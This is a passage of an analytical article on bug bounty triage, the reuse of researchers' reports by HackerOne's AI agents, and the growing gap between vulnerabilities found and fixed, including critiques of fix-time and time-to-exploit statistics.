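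Not every program has retreated. Wordfence, despite its own rise in AI-assisted reports, says its bounties still come to a mid-six-figure sum each year.

### Priority for researchers with a record

Until 2026, HackerOne triaged reports from newcomers and veterans the same way, according to *the world of bug bounty june 3th*, a newsletter for researchers (bugbountyworld, 2026). HackerOne then began sending high-severity reports from established researchers to a human reviewer within hours, and aimed to apply the new routing to every submission by the end of July. Lee says the routing system weighs severity, the researcher's record and which analyst has the right skills, and helps separate a trusted researcher from a new account running only automated tools.

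HackerOne also made it harder to submit reports. Between July and September it began requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to a bounty program, though disclosure programs remain open to all. Its AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it, and the program can reopen the report.

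Sprague defends the priority rule by arguing that triagers' attention is now the scarce resource and that "a good finding shouldn't wait behind a hundred automated guesses". Sprague acknowledges that researchers with weaker records wait longer, and says the rule is right only if researchers are ranked fairly. In Sprague's view, they should rise on the quality of their submissions, not seniority or volume, so that a sharp newcomer climbs quickly and a famous researcher who coasts loses their place. They should also be able to see their standing, rebuild it, and keep it when someone closes a report unfairly.

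Those conditions are in tension. If the routing uses something like HackerOne's Signal average, a newcomer can rise or fall fast because a few good reports or bad closures make up most of the average. For example, a newcomer with one accepted report, worth 7 points, and two real flaws that a triager wrongly closed as "not applicable", at −5 each, averages −1. A veteran with 100 accepted reports and the same two wrong closures still averages about 6.8. The newcomer goes to the back of the queue and waits longer for the next decision. Fairness to newcomers therefore depends heavily on how often triagers and agents close reports wrongly and how quickly someone corrects them. Agents that only match the accuracy of human analysts would still hurt newcomers if human analysts often make this mistake.

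The rule also doesn't favour people over machines. A company whose agent checks every flaw with a validator before submitting could build an excellent record, while a student usually can't. And students are losing the easy flaws whose bounties used to pay for their practice. Lee says HackerOne uses its data to spot promising researchers and give them access to suitable programs. That would help, but Lee doesn't say how many researchers have benefited.

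Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer of HackerOne who oversaw the first bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon, is less hopeful. In a talk reported by The Stack, she said the push towards automation would threaten security professionals' careers unless they fought to stay involved. Sprague recommends nearly the opposite, that researchers adopt the tools and move on to harder problems, which is good advice for those who already know how to do the harder work.

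### Researchers' reports as material for AI

In January 2026 HackerOne marketed its own testing agents as refined on "proprietary exploit intelligence", which some researchers suspected meant their reports. In February Sprague denied that the company trained AI models on those reports. The argument returned in August, when the researcher Joel Margolis criticised the company.

HackerOne's defence rests on a distinction between training a model on a report and giving it the report as context. Training a model on the report about the shop that pays the same refund twice would adjust the model's internal numbers, and might make it more likely to try double refunds at other shops. If HackerOne only supplies the report as context, an agent reads it to answer a question, such as whether someone has already reported the flaw, and the model doesn't change. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and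 Prins, 2026) says the company only supplies reports as context. According to the paper, HackerOne does not train, fine-tune or otherwise improve models on confidential data from researchers or customers, and its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, may neither keep the data nor train on it.

The CyberSec Guru, an independent blog, accepts this account but says the argument about training misses the larger issue. HackerOne's product page says Hai refines its testing using more than 12 years of real-world vulnerability data. The technical documentation says this knowledge comes from frameworks that experts wrote using research, industry standards and experience from the researcher community. It also says that HackerOne does not pool or reuse confidential reports, and that agents attacking a customer's system can't see past reports unless a user supplies one, for example to check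 whether a fix worked.

A researcher's idea could still end up in the product even if all of that is true. For example, a HackerOne expert who has read many refund reports might write an instruction to try every claim from two browser windows at once. The agents could then follow that instruction at every customer, even though neither they nor any model had been given the reports.

The best case for HackerOne is that security knowledge has always spread this way. Penetration testers apply what they learn from one client's flaws to the next client, and nobody owns a technique such as trying a refund twice. The researcher agreed to a bounty and received it. HackerOne also can't detect duplicates or check fixes without processing reports, and researchers benefit when it does so quickly.

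The researchers' strongest argument is that a bounty pays for one flaw at one company, but software can then try the technique behind it on thousands of systems at almost no extra cost. A person who learned the technique could use it on perhaps a few dozen clients. The software also becomes part of a product that competes with the researcher who invented the technique. If this is right, a new technique stops being scarce soon after its inventor reports it, and by Sprague's own account of bounties, its price should then fall. Researchers would be right to read HackerOne's terms closely, because a promise not to train models doesn't rule out this kind of reuse.

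As a remedy, Prins has suggested that HackerOne apply a researcher's new technique across its customers' systems and pay the researcher for the wider effect. Deciding who deserves the money would be hard, because several people may arrive at the same technique independently, or an agent may find it without help. According to The CyberSec Guru, HackerOne describes the scheme as a vision for the future, so for now a researcher who reports a new technique gets the bounty for the flaw it uncovered.

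## What should defenders do when flaws are found faster than they are fixed?

By 2026 Sprague was telling companies that finding flaws was no longer their main problem. She wrote in the July essay that a report "isn't risk reduced; it's risk identified", because the flaw stays open until somebody repairs it. In the spring interview with McKinsey, she said the advantage would go to the organisation that "can reduce its risk exposure the fastest", not the one that finds the most vulnerabilities.

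HackerOne calls the growing gap between the flaws an organisation knows of and those it has fixed "exposure debt". The company tried to measure it in a 2026 study, using 92,194 valid reports from the year to June 2026 and a survey of 111 security leaders at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. According to HackerOne, open valid reports rose 131% in two years, and open critical ones rose 123%. Over the same period, the average time to resolve a critical flaw fell 61%, and the average for all severities fell from 135 days to 62. In the survey, 70% of the leaders said validated findings were entering their backlog faster than their teams could fix them.

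### How fixing can speed up while the backlog grows

Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports a month and closes 80. Its backlog grows by 20 a month, whether each of those 80 took ten days to fix or a hundred. If it started with 366 open reports, it would have 846 two years later, an increase of 131%. To stop the growth, it has to close more reports each month.

If teams took reports in order of arrival, a growing backlog would make fixes slower, because each new report would wait behind more old ones. So if the average resolution time is falling, teams are probably leaving some reports behind and fixing newer or easier ones first. The average doesn't include the reports left behind, because a report has no resolution time until someone resolves it. For example, a team that fixes five easy flaws in 10 days each and five hard ones in 200 days each averages 105 days. If the next year it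 fixes only five easy ones, again in 10 days each, its average drops to 10 days, though it has fixed half as many flaws.

In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, HackerOne executives Aggarwal and Singh report that the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 80% in the year to March 2026, but the number of flaws that customers fixed each month also fell, by about 46%. The share of critical reports that customers resolved dropped from over 83% to under 40%. Aggarwal and Singh suggest that teams may be fixing flaws selectively, and they advise companies to track the backlog and the share of reports resolved alongside the speed of fixing.

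Part of this may come from how Aggarwal and Singh grouped the reports, which they don't specify. If they grouped them by month of arrival, then by the end of March 2026 teams had had almost a year to fix the reports from April 2025, but at most a month to fix the newest ones. The only March reports with a fix time would be those fixed within weeks. The average fix time, the number fixed and the share fixed would all fall over the year even if every team worked as before. Aggarwal and Singh also write that the backlog grew 21-fold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with 131% in two years unless they started counting from near zero. If a company starts counting at zero and leaves 20 more reports open each month, its backlog grows from 20 after the first month to 240 after the twelfth, a 12-fold rise without any change in how it works.

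HackerOne has used the speed of fixing to make opposite points. In *H1 Platform Delivers Continuous Threat Exposure Management at AI Scale*, it presents the 80% drop as something it achieved for its customers. But when HackerOne (2026) launched a validation service in April, it said remediation had improved by "just 19%" in a year and was failing to keep pace. A fairer measure would take all reports from a given month and count how many were fixed within, say, 90 days.

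Outside sources give more support to the claim that the backlog is growing than to the claim that fixes are getting faster. *Security Stagflation*, written by Atkinson for the non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier and that the average time to resolve them fully rose from 32 days to 43. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they detected from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

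HackerOne and Verizon may disagree about how quickly flaws are fixed because they measure different work. Reports to HackerOne mostly concern a company's own software, which its engineers can change directly, whereas the government's list covers products that thousands of organisations have to patch. Averages can also leave out flaws that stay open for a long time. In data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, according to Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*. Slow cases pile up in any backlog, so this doesn't mean most flaws take that long to fix.

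### How long do defenders have?

Sprague told McKinsey that the time between discovery and exploitation had fallen "from over two years in 2018 to less than a day today". Her likely source is the Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, because its figures match closely. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018 and zero for those from 2026. The site starts counting when a flaw becomes public, which can be long after someone discovers it. It also includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of the total.

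The trend is unreliable at both ends. Jericho (2026), who works on a commercial vulnerability database, points out in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody was tracking exploitation systematically in 2018. The US government's list began only in November 2021, and the site treats the date a flaw joined that list as a sign of when exploitation started. A flaw that attackers used within days in June 2018 could therefore be recorded as first exploited more than three years later, unless another database holds an earlier date. The recent figures leave out slow cases, as HackerOne's fix times may too, because a flaw published in 2026 can't yet have gone two years before its first attack. The 2026 median is also based on only 44 flaws.

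Other measures show a smaller fall in the same direction. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that this gap was 63 days in 2018–19. Atkinson reports that Mandiant's latest estimate is minus seven days, so attacks now start, on average, a week before a patch exists. The average time to exploitation that the security company Rapid7 measured fell from 61 days to 28.5 in a year, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives that figure for the exploitation Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Sprague is therefore right that defenders often have little or no time once attackers want to exploit a flaw, but the window in 2018 was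 probably closer to two months than two years.

Patching faster can't prevent an attack that comes before the patch, so defenders need another way to keep attackers from reaching the flaw. Atkinson advises companies to work out within minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects them, by checking whether they run the software, whether they use the vulnerable part and whether an attacker can reach it. If all three are true, the company can cut off the route to the flaw, for example by blocking outside connections to the affected server until a patch is ready. Atkinson thinks this could remove much of the danger in the days before a patch exists. Defenders can't start until somebody has noticed the flaw or the attacks, but blocking a connection can be much quicker than waiting for a patch and installing it.

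### Testing and validation

HackerOne sells testing agents, a validation service and a product that drafts plans for fixes, so Sprague has a commercial interest in most of the advice that follows.

Sprague's first recommendation is to have AI agents test a company's systems before attackers do. HackerOne did something similar when it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on its own production code and, according to HackerOne, found a critical flaw that allowed remote code execution. But testing also produces more reports. If the company that closes 80 reports a month adds an agent that finds 30 more flaws a month, its backlog grows by 50 a month instead of 20. It is still better to know about the flaws, since they were there anyway, but the company gains little unless it fixes the dangerous ones. Even vendors with early access to strong models struggled to fix flaws. Atkinson notes that when Anthropic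 first reported on Project Glasswing in May, less than 1% of the vulnerabilities found had patches.

The second is automated validation. In the July essay, Sprague wrote that the bottleneck is "everything upstream" of the repair, such as confirming that a flaw is real and deciding who should handle it. The security leaders in HackerOne's survey said validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. If they meant elapsed time, validation is a minor delay, about 2% of the 62 days an average fix takes. If they meant working time, validating 20 critical findings a month would keep nearly four people busy, and automation could free them to work on fixes.

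Some outside evidence supports automating this step. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large firms closed or shelved findings they had not confirmed. Closing an unconfirmed finding makes the backlog look smaller but may leave a real flaw in place. As with XBOW's validators, though, automation will probably help less with business logic flaws than with cross-site scripting.

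### Fewer handoffs

Sprague told McKinsey that organisations tend to break down when one team passes a flaw to another. Suppose a report goes through five teams, and each leaves it for a week before spending a day on it. The fix takes 40 days, of which only five are work. If three teams did the same five days of work, the fix would take 14 fewer days because the report would wait two fewer times. Sprague expects companies to bring the people who build, run and protect software closer together, with shared data and priorities.

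This would shorten the wait for each fix, but the company still couldn't close more than 80 reports a month unless its engineers had more time for fixing. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that security work usually comes second because companies press engineers to ship new features. Aggarwal and Singh recommend setting aside engineers and blocks of time for the backlog. This addresses the lack of time more directly, though HackerOne would find it the hardest advice to sell as software.

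### Ranking by context

A company that can't fix every flaw has to choose which ones to fix. Many companies sort flaws by a standard severity score from 0 to 10. Sprague objects that such a score doesn't account for where the flaw is.

Suppose a company uses software with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a server, scored at 9.8. The software is on its public payment system and on a test server that has no connection to the internet or to other systems and holds only invented customer data. Anyone can try to attack the payment system, and a successful attacker could steal card details or redirect payments. To attack the test server, someone would have to get into the building, and would find nothing of value. The company should fix the payment system immediately, or restrict access to it until a fix is ready. The test server can wait for the next routine update. A flaw scored at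 6 on the payment system may well deserve attention before the 9.8 on the test server.

This is the part of Sprague's advice with the best outside support. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, looked at how many of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to be exploited or had more than a 10% estimated chance of exploitation. According to Atkinson, only about 7% met either condition, and the number that organisations urgently needed to patch had stayed almost flat. Even among known exploited flaws, only 32% give an attacker an immediate way in, according to the security company runZero. Standard ratings are also becoming less complete, because since April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database has prioritised exploited flaws and flaws in important software, with no scheduled date for analysing the rest.

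The 7% figure also makes exposure debt look less alarming, since a backlog can double without the dangerous part growing much. But the figure applies to publicly catalogued flaws in software that many organisations use. A double-refund bug in one shop's own code never enters that catalogue, so nobody publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it. For the flaws that bug bounty researchers typically report, the company has to judge that risk itself.

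Context can be wrong or go out of date. The test server may hold a password that also works on the payment system, or an engineer may connect it to the network next month. HackerOne argues that AI makes such mistakes more dangerous, because attackers can use AI to combine several medium-severity flaws into a critical attack. Atkinson recommends that every decision to delay a fix have a named owner and an expiry date, and that the company automatically reopen the decision if attackers start using the flaw. That seems a necessary addition to Sprague's advice, because low-priority flaws can otherwise easily go unfixed indefinitely.

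### Who approves the fix?

Sprague compares automatic code fixes to self-driving cars, because critical systems leave almost no room for error. She told McKinsey that AI can reliably propose fixes in new projects but "cannot safely untangle complex, legacy architectural issues", so experts have to oversee that work.

For example, a model might fix the double refund by allowing only one refund per order. That would stop the attack, and the shop's existing tests might all pass, but a customer who returned two items from the same order in separate parcels would get money back for only one. Someone who knows how the shop handles returns would probably notice. In an old system, though, the rule for separate returns may exist only in the code and in the memory of an engineer who has left.

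Atkinson and Resilient Cyber agree that drafting a patch is only part of a fix, since someone has to test it, release it and make sure it hasn't broken anything else. There is less evidence for a fixed limit on what AI can repair. According to Atkinson, seven autonomous systems in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then. Sprague gives no figures for how often AI fixes fail in old systems compared with new ones.

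By July Sprague had broadened the rule. She wrote that AI "can draft the patch but not certify it", and didn't limit this to critical or old systems. If a person has to approve every fix, approval becomes the new bottleneck. Even if a model drafted 200 fixes a month, the company's backlog would still grow by 20 if its engineers could check only 80. The narrower rule that Sprague gave McKinsey is more practical. Under that rule, the company could let automated tests approve routine changes on the isolated test server and save its engineers' time for the payment system.
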